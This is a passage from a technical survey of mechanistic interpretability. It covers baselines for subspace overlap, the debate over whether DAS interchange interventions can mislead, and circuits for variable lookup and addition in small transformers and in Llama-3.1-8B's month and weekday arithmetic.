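For two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions, the squared dot product averages 1/*d*. Adding up *k*² of these and dividing by *k* gives an expected overlap of *k*/*d*. For two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, that is 8/4,096, or about 0.002. A researcher who measured 0.002 between a controller and an executor might take it for striking evidence of separation, but two meaningless subspaces would do just as well. (Feucht and colleagues average the cosines without squaring them. On their measure, random subspaces of this size would score about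 0.04.)

This baseline can also be too strict, because activations don't fill the whole space. If they varied along only 100 directions, two random 8-dimensional subspaces drawn from those directions would overlap by 0.08. A measured overlap of 0.01 would then be low, although it is five times the baseline for the full space. The comparison subspaces, like the random controls for swaps, should therefore come from the directions that the activations use. Learning the controller twice from different starting points also helps. If the two versions overlap by only 0.01 with each other, a similar overlap with the executor is very little evidence that the controller and executor are separate.

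Random directions are also a common control for interventions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream, to test a direction that distinguishes languages. The control is a random vector of the same length, which is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the language direction in the model's 2,048 dimensions. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the direction from the effect of adding any vector of that length.

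One random vector is not enough as a control, though. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a hand-built steering direction flipped a model's choice in 48% of cases. Twenty random directions of the same length flipped it in 16% to 58%, with an average of 40%. Compared with only one of these, the steering could have looked three times as effective as chance or worse than chance. (Steele and colleagues' random-subspace controls were similarly unstable.) A subspace of at most four dimensions, learned with DAS, did control the choice.

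### A swap can work through a path the model does not use

A swap along a direction can change the answer only if the base and the donor have different values along it and the output can respond to the change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that these two properties can come from unrelated directions. The first can come from a *disconnected* direction, which varies from prompt to prompt but has no effect on the output, and the second from a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but has nearly the same value on every prompt. A swap along the sum of the two can work perfectly even though the network uses neither to do the task.

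Their example is a tiny network that outputs its input unchanged. For an input *x*, the hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third does all the work. Let the base input be 1 and the donor input 5, so that the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now swap along the direction **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead:

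1. The base has a value of 1/√2 along **v** and the donor has 5/√2. The difference, 4/√2, comes entirely from the disconnected value.
2. The swap adds this difference times **v** to the base's state, which is (2, 2, 0).
3. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output again matches the donor's, but the third value is still 1. The swap has instead made the second value nonzero, though it is 0 on every real input. Copying the first two values separately would have given (5, 0, 1) and left the output at 1. The output changes only because **v** combines the first two values, so a difference in the first also changes the second.

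Ablation doesn't expose the problem either. Removing the part of the state along **v** turns (*x*, 0, *x*) into (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), and the output becomes 0 for every input. **v** therefore seems to carry the signal by both tests.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common among MLP neurons. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity can't affect the layer's output. Networks can also contain quantities that a probe can read but the network never uses, and the disconnected part can vary with these.

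They found an example in a task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John handing something over, and the model has to name Mary as the person who receives it. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal there and in the residual stream, then swapped it between sentences with the names in opposite orders:

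| What the swap replaced (layer 8, last token) | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The preference is the difference between the scores of the two names. A fall of 100% means they tie on average, and a larger fall means the wrong name scores higher. Swapping the entire MLP activation slightly increased the preference for the right name, while swapping one direction inside it reduced the preference by almost half. Most of that reduction disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. In the residual stream, by contrast, swapping the learned direction had a similar effect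 to swapping the whole state.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such cases as ordinary facts about distributed representations. Their main argument uses the same tiny network. They take the direction the network actually uses, (0, 0, 1), and remove its disconnected part, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, an increase 20% as large as the full direction produces. The genuine direction therefore counts as an illusion too.

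That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The swap formula requires unit vectors, and if you rescale the remainder to length one, the output is 5 and the whole effect remains. But **v** passes the check as well. The network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden state, (0, 2, 1), and removing the disconnected part from either candidate leaves exactly that direction, so the check can't distinguish the genuine direction from the spurious one in this network. Makelov and colleagues similarly concede that the distinction is artificial here, because a rotation of the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the two directions. They think real transformers are different, since the rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream.

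Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They consider the MLP direction a failure to find anything because it changed only 4.2% of the answers. They note that a model can lose half of its preference by going from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence, without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect this large would reliably change the answer. Both points seem right. A strict accuracy score would have flagged this direction, but it would also rule out a real component that carries a third of the signal.

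The two groups disagree more about whether to call these cases illusions than about the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the signal in the residual stream after layer 8, with an IIA of 70%, and almost none in the MLP. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that later work by Jørgensen and colleagues supports the view that whether these cases are illusions depends on the definition of causality. For the controller hypothesis, the practical issue is whether the network normally uses the subspace, and a successful swap does not establish that under any definition.

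Searching in the residual stream reduces the risk, because many later layers read from it and fewer directions are disconnected from all of them. The whole-state comparison that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend would also have caught the MLP direction, since swapping the whole MLP had the opposite effect. Researchers can also exclude ineffective directions from the search. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that linear probes trained to detect a concept relied partly on directions with little capacity to influence later activations. Restricting the probes to between 8 and 128 high-capacity directions made them much more effective for steering, particularly in early and middle layers, and they still detected the concept about as well.

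In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues objected that a direction trained this way may only make the model return the donor's answer. The same problem can arise in arithmetic. In the earlier example, with "7 + 3" as the base and "9 − 2" as the donor, the model would return 7 instead of 4. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend training on many pairs and testing on different ones.

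### A flexible enough map can fit any algorithm

DAS rotates the network's state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. But the underlying theory, known as causal abstraction, doesn't require a rotation. It allows any reversible map between the network's state and the variables of the hypothesised algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that without further restrictions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, provided that:

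1. the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
2. no layer loses information, so that different inputs always lead to different states;
3. for every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer makes the network give that answer;
4. the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
5. the network solves the task.

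The false positive depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Because each state identifies its prompt, the map can convert the state for "7 + 3" into the list "plus, 7, 3". Swapping in the operation from "9 − 2" changes the list to "minus, 7, 3". The map can then convert this list into any state from which the network outputs 4. The swap would succeed even though the map, rather than the network, had done the subtraction.

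The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and training may not find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task with Mary and John. The hypothesised algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, and they also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes a network that gets the answers right.

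Restricting the map to rotations removes most of this freedom. A rotation can't look up a prompt and compute its answer, and the theorem no longer applies. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a powerful non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance, as a useful test's score should.

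However, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Geiger and colleagues saw a related effect when DAS raised IIA in very wide random networks. Linearity also doesn't prevent the problem that Makelov and colleagues describe, since their misleading subspace is a single direction.

A search restricted to linear maps can miss a controller stored in a curved form. This need not affect Fourier features, because a circle lies in a plane and swapping the whole plane changes the number correctly. For other codes, a researcher has to choose between a linear map that may miss the variable and a flexible map that may seem to find a variable the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for this choice and suggest deciding case by case.

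Harder test data helps expose false positives with both kinds of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, IIA was low, a problem that new sentences with familiar names had not revealed. An arithmetic test therefore needs numbers that were absent from training, not just new pairs of prompts. Even if 7 and 3 never appear together in training, a flexible map could learn how to treat each of them from other examples.

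### A selective subspace can still interfere with others

Even if a subspace passes all these checks and responds mainly to one operation, changing it could still disturb the others. *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) tested this with operations on meaning rather than on numbers. Four language models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The company hired new engineers" follows from "The company hired three new engineers last month". The experimenters then altered the second sentence in one of six ways, such as negating it, replacing "hired" with its antonym "fired", or making it more specific by changing "engineers" to "software engineers".

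For each of 1,800 such pairs, they subtracted the model's activations on the original from those on the altered version. For each operation, they then found the four directions that captured most of the variation in these differences. A classifier given the differences projected onto these subspaces identified the operation with 84.8% to 99% accuracy at the best layers, compared with about 17% for guessing. This is weaker evidence for a controller than the accuracy suggests, because the classifier used the difference between two runs, which is never available to the model when it processes a single pair of sentences.

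The subspaces overlapped considerably. Aljaafari and colleagues measured selectivity as the average squared size of an operation's changes inside its own subspace, divided by the average for other operations' changes in that same subspace. A ratio of 1 means no selectivity. The best layers reached 1.16 to 2.07, depending on the model and component. In the residual stream, where a controller subspace would have to be, the highest ratio was only 1.35. All these ratios were statistically significant, but they are far below what separate modules would produce.

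Next they steered the models with a direction from one operation on sentences altered by another, and counted how often the answer moved to the target label. Most combinations did little more than random directions of the same length. The largest effect came from using the direction for specification on antonym sentences, which moved the answer 11.2 percentage points more often than chance. Selectivity did not predict which operations would interfere:

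| Operation | Average selectivity | Average interference with other operations |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction ("engineers" to "staff") | 2.13 | 2.8 points |
| Specification | 1.21 | Source of the two largest effects (11.2 and 9.5 points) |
| Negation | 1.03 | 1.8 points, the lowest |

The two measures can diverge because selectivity describes where activity lies on normal inputs, while interference also depends on what later layers do with that activity. In the two-neuron switch, the neurons combine an operation and an operand from perpendicular directions. A later layer could also use the operation's direction as a small contribution to one of the operands. Swapping plus for minus would then change that operand, even though the two subspaces don't overlap.

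Low interference can also mislead, because a direction that has no effect cannot interfere with anything. Gemma-4B had the highest selectivity of the four models (2.07), but steering barely affected it within or across operations. The interference figures average over all models and layers, including those where steering was ineffective, so they probably understate the interference where steering works. An arithmetic study should report both how often swapping the controller changes the operation and how often the same swap disturbs an operand.

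Another weakness of the experiment is that each operation always leads to the same label. Negation, antonyms and quantifiers all turn the second sentence into a contradiction, so some of the apparent structure could reflect the answer rather than the operation. Aljaafari and colleagues ran controls for this but did not combine every operation with every label. One of their labels also looks wrong. They treat "The company hired new staff" as not following from the sentence about engineers, but it does, so successful steering towards their target label for abstraction may produce a wrong answer.

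Arithmetic has the same confound. With positive operands, addition always gives a larger answer than subtraction on the same numbers, so a direction that seems to represent the operation might represent the size of the answer. Researchers can control for this by including prompts such as "3 + 4" and "9 − 2", which use different operations but have the same answer.

Some interference may come from components that many directions share. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) measured overlaps of 0.18 to 0.38 between concept subspaces in language models, and found that the overlap predicts how well steering can combine concepts or suppress one of them. In *DecodeShare* (2026), steering vectors for a range of tasks all had a substantial component in one common subspace. Removing some of that component made steering more reliable across different wordings of the prompt but slightly reduced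 its average effect. Removing too much weakened the steering itself, so researchers can't simply treat the shared component as noise and subtract it to get cleanly separate subspaces.

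## A small transformer that looks up variables and then adds

To answer a prompt that contains "f = 17" followed by "f + 19", a network has to find the value of f before it can add. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained a small transformer on such problems and traced how it finds the value and how it adds. The part that finds the value is a controller in one of the senses used here, because it determines which inputs the addition applies to, and the part that adds is an executor.

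### The task and the network

The network adds modulo 59, and prompts can use 12 variables. Each prompt has 16 tokens. The first 12 hold the variable assignments, with random padding so that the network can't rely on fixed positions. Each assignment is a variable's name followed directly by its value. The last four tokens are a plus sign, the two operands and an equals sign. Without the padding, one prompt reads "c 1 f 17 a 42 + f 19 =", and the answer is 36. In other prompts, the operands are two variables or two numbers.

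Exoo and colleagues kept two kinds of problem out of the training data. About 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers never appeared in any form. If they held out 1 + 3, they also held out "c + 3" with c = 1 and "1 + c" with c = 3. They also barred certain variables from one of the two operand positions, so "14 + b" might appear in training and "b + 14" only in the test.

The transformer has two layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 128 dimensions, and 512 MLP neurons, all in the second layer. The experimenters removed the first layer's MLP because they found the task did not need it. The trained network scores above 98% on problems with zero, one and two variables. It gets 99.6% right when variables appear in new positions and 99.4% right on new pairs of numbers.

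### From a variable to its value

On the prompt above, the network works as follows:

1. In layer 1, the token 17 attends to the token just before it, f. The head adds a transformed copy of f's vector to the residual stream at 17, so that position now holds both a number and a label. In the same way, 1 gets the label c and 42 gets the label a.
2. Also in layer 1, the equals sign attends to the two operands. It receives the same label for f, along with a transformed copy of 19.
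3. In layer 2, the equals sign's query contains the label f, and the key of each assigned value contains that value's own label. The score is highest when the labels match, so the equals sign attends to 17. It attends to 19 as well, which needs no lookup.
4. The layer-2 output-value circuit copies both numbers, in transformed form, into the residual stream at the equals sign.
5. The MLP adds them using Fourier features, and the output matrix gives 36 the highest score.

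The first step depends on three patterns in the layer-1 query-key weights. Number tokens and the positions used for assignments both give higher attention scores to variables, and later positions generally score higher than earlier ones. Together, these patterns pick out the nearest variable to the left of a value, which is always the variable that value is assigned to.

The lookup is a modified induction head. In an induction head, a common circuit, one attention layer labels each token with the token before it, and a second layer uses those labels to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Here the copied number goes into an MLP instead of directly to the output. The hand-built machine of Giannou and colleagues also fetches numbers by matching addresses, but this network learned the matching during training.

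### Evidence that one adder serves both kinds of prompt

Let OV₂(*a*) be the vector that the layer-2 output-value circuit produces from the original embedding of the number *a*. If the MLP receives only the two numbers, the residual stream at the equals sign just before the MLP should point in the same direction as OV₂(*a*) + OV₂(*b*). Exoo and colleagues found a cosine similarity very close to 1, and a much lower one when they shuffled the operands. With a cosine of 0.99, for example, the part of the residual stream at right angles to this sum would be only about 14% as long as the part along it. The label f, which was needed for the query at the equals sign one step earlier, must therefore make up a small part of what the MLP receives.

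They also compared prompts that express the same sum in different ways, such as "3 + 4" and "b + 4" with b = 3. These prompts produced nearly the same vector at the input to the MLP, while prompts with different sums produced much less similar vectors. A number the network has looked up therefore reaches the adder in nearly the same form as one written in the prompt.

To test the adder alone, they bypassed the lookup entirely and computed

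W_U(MLP₂(OV₂(*a*) + OV₂(*b*)))

for every pair of numbers, where W_U is the output matrix. The answer was right for 99.94% of pairs, which means about two errors in 3,481. Since this includes the pairs that the network never saw in training, the adder is not a table of memorised sums. Linear probes trained before the MLP could not predict the network's answer, while probes trained after it could, so the addition happens inside the MLP.

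The evidence for Fourier features is weaker, because the published plot shows only one neuron. Its input closely matches a cosine of the first number plus a cosine of the second, both with 11 cycles per 59. Other research makes it likely that the remaining neurons are similar, and that the adder in *Assign and Add* is not a peculiarity of one training run. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed hundreds of trained circuits, also modulo 59. They found that first-layer MLP neurons fit the same two-cosine form across the architectures they studied, including the ones thought to use different algorithms. They dispute an earlier report by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that small changes in settings or initial weights led networks to learn different algorithms for modular addition.

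The MLP receives a plain sum of two vectors, so its input doesn't depend on which number came first. OV₂(7) + OV₂(3) is the same vector as OV₂(3) + OV₂(7). This doesn't matter for addition, but an MLP with this input would give the same answer for 7 − 3 and 3 − 7. A network that also subtracted would have to represent the second number differently, perhaps by negating it. The sum also rules out one of the swaps described earlier. No subspace just before the MLP can hold the first operand alone, because every direction there depends on both operands in the same way.

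### The adder develops before the lookup

In roughly the first 5,000 training steps, the network learns to add plain numbers with 100% accuracy. By the end of this phase, a probe can recover a variable's name from the position of its value about 80% of the time, but the equals sign still attends only to operands that are numbers. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the equals sign begins to attend to both operands, whether they are numbers or variables, the labels begin to match sharply in layer 2, and accuracy on problems with variables jumps.

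The network took much longer to learn to look up one variable, b. Until about step 14,500 it failed completely on two-variable problems with b as the second operand, because attention from the equals sign to b in layer 1 was too weak. This failure was gone by step 16,000. (*Assign and Add* is inconsistent about which position b was held out from. Its description of the data excludes b from the first position, but its analysis of training treats the second as the held-out one.) In another run with the same settings, the jumps came at different times and the slow case was k as the first operand. So the lookup was less uniform than the adder for much of training. Each variable's name contributes its own attention score, and a general rule for looking up variables appeared only once all the scores were high enough.

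A simplified version of the network suggests why an existing adder helps the lookup to form. Suppose the prompt asks for f + 19 with f = 17, and the equals sign gives an attention weight *p* to 19 and *q* to 17. In the simplified model, the adder's neurons square their inputs, and the scores for the three relevant answers are:

- 2*pq* for 36, the correct sum
- *p*² for 38, which is 19 + 19
- *q*² for 34, which is 17 + 17

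Before the model learns the lookup, *p* is large and *q* is small. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.05, 36 scores 0.08 and 38 scores 0.64, so the model wrongly answers 38. But doubling *q* doubles the score for 36, so gradient descent strengthens the attention to 17. Across many prompts, the relevant values share a label that matches the variable in the question. Exoo and colleagues prove that the main effect of one gradient step is to make each label match itself. Once both weights reach 0.5, 36 scores 0.5, while 34 and 38 score 0.25 each.

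The proof takes the adder and the layer-1 labels as given. It also assumes that the embeddings are all at right angles and that each attention layer copies them into a new orthogonal subspace. A reader could mistake this for evidence of separate subspaces, but it is a premise and nobody measured it in the trained network. Strictly applied, it would not even fit. Giving a separate direction to each of 59 numbers, 12 variables, 16 positions, 12 labels and 59 transformed numbers would take 158 dimensions, and the network has 128. (Numbers stored on a few circles need far fewer directions, so separate subspaces remain possible.)

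### How much data the combination needs

Exoo and colleagues also trained networks on different mixtures of data for 30,000 steps each. The adder generalised to all pairs of numbers only if the training data included about 25% or more of them. For two-variable problems, the network needed about one two-variable prompt for every five prompts with plain numbers. Learning to add numbers did not by itself enable the network to add two variables. Longer training might have lowered both thresholds.

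This kind of dependence seems to be common. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions, such as sorting a string or keeping only its vowels. Accuracy on new sequences fell steadily as the training data covered the tested positions or pairings of functions less well. They also found that such tests can overstate generalisation, because networks trained only on final answers did well on a new sequence mainly when it always gave the same result as a sequence from training. When the researchers removed these equivalences, accuracy dropped almost to zero.

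The tests in *Assign and Add* contain equivalences too, because b + 14 always equals 14 + b. The network still has to route b from a new position, but it then computes a sum it saw in training. The held-out pairs of numbers may have the same weakness. The paper describes removing 1 + 3 in all its forms but doesn't mention 3 + 1. If the experimenters removed each ordered pair independently, about 70% of the held-out pairs appeared in reverse order in the training data, and the adder receives the same input for both orders. This would make the 25% threshold look lower than it is, since a random quarter of the ordered pairs covers about 44% of the unordered ones. It can't fully account for the 99.4% accuracy, however, because even if every error fell on pairs whose reverse was also held out, the network would have answered about 98% of those correctly.

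### It selects operands, not operations

Attention does the lookup and the MLP does the addition, so the two jobs are separate by component and by depth. This separation comes partly from the design, because the only MLP sits after both attention layers and the network had hardly anywhere else to add. The reuse of the adder is also partly due to layer 2 having only one head, since every number, whether looked up or written, has to pass through the same output-value circuit. With several heads, looked-up numbers could arrive in different directions from written ones and might need their own adder. The output-value circuit still had to learn to pass on the number 17 while mostly leaving behind the label f, which is held at the same position. A stronger test of modularity would be whether a network with MLPs in both layers and several heads still learned a single adder.

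At the position of 17, the query-key circuit uses the label and the output-value circuit uses the number, so the two probably occupy at least partly distinct directions in the residual stream. This is untested, because Exoo and colleagues did not swap any subspaces, and the head is as wide as the stream, so either circuit could read all 128 dimensions. A researcher could test it by replacing the label f at the equals sign with the label a after layer 1, before the looked-up number arrives there. If the network then answered 42 + 19 = 61, or 2 modulo 59, that would show that the label selects the operand.

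Wu, Geiger and Millière (*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, 2025) ran a swap of this kind on a larger network that follows chains such as "b = 8, q = b, z = q" to find the value of z. They reduced the 512-dimensional residual stream to its 256 main directions of variation (principal components), then trained sparse classifiers to find which components best predicted numbers and which best predicted variable names. This gave 10 components for numbers and 26 for names. Swapping the number components produced the predicted change in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name components did so in 87.08%.

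This is direct evidence that the stored name and the stored number each have a small subspace that the network uses. It is weaker evidence that the two subspaces are separate, because each donor program targeted only one of them, and principal components are always at right angles to each other. When the answer is on the first line of the program, the network often doesn't use the general mechanism and instead relies on a shortcut, learned early in training, that copies the number straight to the end. The experiment includes the lookup swap that *Assign and Add* lacks, but it doesn't test the adder because the task involves no arithmetic.

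A larger limitation of *Assign and Add* is that its task has only one operation. Every prompt contains a plus sign in the same place, so the network never has to select an operation. The lookup is a controller only in the sense that it selects inputs, which attention already makes easy. The detailed analysis, including the tests of the adder, also covers only one trained network, although the second run reproduced the course of learning and the attention patterns recurred across initialisations.

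The design may also depend on every number token having a fixed meaning. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained four-layer transformers on problems in which the symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next, so the network has to work out each symbol's meaning from earlier examples. The networks reached almost perfect accuracy without circular representations. They learned to copy the answer from an earlier example, even one with the operands reversed, to recognise the symbol that works like zero in addition, and to rule out impossible answers. Transformers therefore don't always build a shared adder when a task involves arithmetic.

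### Applying a function without a code for it

The operation in *Assign and Add* never changes. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies nearly the opposite case, a network that has to apply a different function in each prompt but never calculates anything. The prompt defines symbols as colours, such as A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and defines a function by example. For instance, "B S D = pink blue pink" shows that S gives the colour of the third symbol, then that of the first, then that of the third again, so the answer to "A S B" should be "blue red blue". The transformer has two encoder layers, which process the prompt, and two decoder layers, which produce the answer. It gets 94% of new problems right.

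The network solves the problem by matching positions. In the example that defines S, it labels each colour on the right with the position of its symbol on the left, which gives 3, 1, 3. In the list of colours, it labels red with 1 and blue with 3, the positions of A and B in the question. The decoder then steps through 3, 1, 3, and at each step an attention head finds the colour with the matching label. *Assign and Add* found the same kind of matching in layer 2, except that the labels there are variable names instead of positions.

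Tang and colleagues tested this by swapping the positions of A and B on the side that labels the colours, while holding the other side fixed. As predicted, the main output head's attention moved from red to blue. Randomly shuffling the positions did not have this effect. Accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads do similar work and the experiment left their inputs unchanged. The swap shows that the network uses position separately from colour, and that this circuit is only one of several that produce the answer.

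They then trained linear probes to identify the function from the residual stream and the attention activations at every token. The probes performed at chance, so they detected no linear code for what the function does, even though the network reliably applies whichever function the prompt defines. This is probably because the rule for S is spread over several tokens. The 3, the 1 and the second 3 are at different positions, and no single position holds the whole sequence. A search for a controller subspace at the last token would have found nothing here.

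The mechanism depends on symbol order. Writing the question as "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduces accuracy to chance, because the network always treats the second symbol as the function. But Tang and colleagues found the same circuit in a second network with three encoder and three decoder layers, half as many heads per layer and functions of up to five arguments. One head in that network did work that two heads had shared in the first, so the same procedure can be divided differently among components.

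## One addition mechanism used for numbers, months and weekdays in Llama

The adder in *Assign and Add* belongs to a network that only adds. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, learned arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text and has to add in many settings. Feucht and colleagues found that when the model is asked "What month is six months after August?", it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February, rather than moving halfway round a circle of twelve months. It uses largely the same few neurons to add plain numbers, weekdays and 24-hour times, which makes these neurons a strong candidate for an executor.

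### From August to 8, to 14, to February

Llama does store the months on a circle of twelve, and a probe can find this circle at the token "August" throughout the network. But the addition takes place at the last token of the prompt:

1. By layer 15, attention has copied the offset, six, to the last token.
2. The month arrives by about layer 18, in a form that works like the number 8.
3. The MLP in layer 18 combines the two into 14.
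4. Later layers turn 14 into February. The circle of twelve months reappears at the last token in layers 22 to 25.

Probes could not reliably detect a circular representation of the months at the last token in layer 18, where the answer first appears. The circle should be present there if Llama adds months by rotating around it.

The model's errors are also evidence against rotation. If Llama rotated around a circle, adding four months to January and to November would take the same turn, so the two questions should be equally easy. With offsets of up to 24 months, Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was larger. This fits a model that adds first and then has to subtract multiples of 12. Llama has no general skill at this second step. It does badly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24, and worse than on the matching questions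 about weekdays, months and hours.

### Where Llama adds

Feucht and colleagues first copied the whole residual stream vector at the last token from one prompt into another. If only the offset has reached that token by layer 15, copying the vector from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" should give Saturday, two days after Thursday. Swaps of this kind at layer 15 gave the predicted answer 81% of the time, so the last token held the offset but not yet the weekday.

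To separate the two inputs once both had arrived, they used DAS. These were the best scores at layer 18:

| IIA | Month, day, hour or first number, before the MLP | Offset or second number, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper's main text reports interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 95% for all the month, weekday and hour inputs, although the detailed results for the input month and hour are slightly lower. After the MLP, IIA for the input month falls by about 80 points, while the answer becomes easy to swap. An outdated subspace can't explain the drop, because the search for a subspace started afresh after the MLP. By then, the output no longer depends on a separate copy of the month.

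Swaps before the MLP can change one operand without changing the other. With "two months after April" as the base and "six months after October" as the donor, swapping the month gives December, two months after October. So just before Llama adds the two operands, it keeps them in subspaces that can be changed independently.

Plain addition is the exception, which fits poorly with the claim that all four tasks use the same adder. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the operands are more "fused" in plain sums. The difference may also be partly because a subspace of at most 16 dimensions is too small for operands with 100 possible values, compared with 12 for months.

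### Moving a sum from one task to another

If the tasks share an adder, a sum computed in one should also work in another. The experimenters tested this by swapping the answer between tasks within the combined output subspaces of both. The subspaces for plain addition and months have 16 and 8 dimensions, so the swap replaced at most 24 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

If "6 + 8 =" is the donor and any question about months is the base, the answer should be February. At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, they worked about as often as Llama answers equivalent questions correctly without intervention. The swap did not make Llama answer "14", except in the hours task, where the answers are numbers.

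In the other direction, swapping the state from "six months after August" into any plain addition prompt should change the answer to 14 (8 + 6). Swaps from months into addition produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but the swaps produced 9 and 21 respectively. The state at layer 18 therefore holds the sum before Llama subtracts multiples of 12.

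Feucht and colleagues explain the answers that are 100 too high by noting that calculations with months never require the hundreds digit. The circles they found in Llama fit this explanation because their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Ruling out 114 requires other information, which a question about months may not provide.

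The same method can show what went wrong when Llama gives an incorrect month. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer should be June. On month questions that Llama got wrong, swapping its state into a plain sum gave the correct total in 63% of interventions. In those cases, Llama had apparently added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

Weekdays fit the pattern less neatly. If Monday counts as 1, the sums from weekday questions were 4 too high, as though Monday were 5. A later experiment worked best with Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that this is messy and that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and the later experiment changed only circles that record the last digit, which is 0 for Saturday.

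### What determines the form of the answer

In these swaps, Llama's answer combined the sum from the donor prompt with the answer format of the base prompt. A donor sum of 14 produced "February" when the base prompt asked about months and "14" when it asked for a plain sum. The swapped directions therefore carry the sum, and something outside them determines how Llama expresses it. This fits an executor whose output format is controlled separately.

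The experiments don't isolate a controller subspace. Feucht and colleagues' causal model of the task includes a variable for cycle length (12 for months, 7 for weekdays, 24 for hours and infinity for plain addition). This variable would be a controller of output format, but they used DAS to find only the two inputs and the answer.

A search for the missing controller could use "six months after August" as the base and "four hours after 18:00" as the donor. Their sums are 14 and 22. Swapping in only the donor's format should give 14:00, swapping in only its sum should give October, and swapping in both should give 22:00. The search could fail even if Llama has a separate format controller, because layers after 18 can still attend to the word "month" in the question. If the format reaches the last token only in those later layers, no subspace of that token at layer 18 would contain it.

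The experiments also can't show how Llama selects addition, since every question requires it. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how later layers convert the sum.

### The circles and the tenfold amplification

To find out how Llama represents the sum, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition problems with numbers from 1 to 199. For each period *T* from 1 to 150, one probe predicted the sine of the sum's angle and another its cosine. The signal was clear at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and strong but more diffuse at longer periods. From the longer periods they chose 50 and 100, partly because these suit a base-10 system. The same probes also revealed circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the layer-18 states for months, weekdays and hours.

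The sum of 6 and 8 is 14, which has remainder 0 on the circle of period 2 and remainder 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. A sum of 4 has the same remainders but would give April instead of February, so Llama also needs a longer period. On a circle of period 20, 4 and 14 are half a turn apart.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the model uses these circles by changing the sum they encode. At layer 18, they replaced the state **h** with

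**h** + (α*r* sin θ − *ŝ*) **w**_sin/‖**w**_sin‖² + (α*r* cos θ − *ĉ*) **w**_cos/‖**w**_cos‖²

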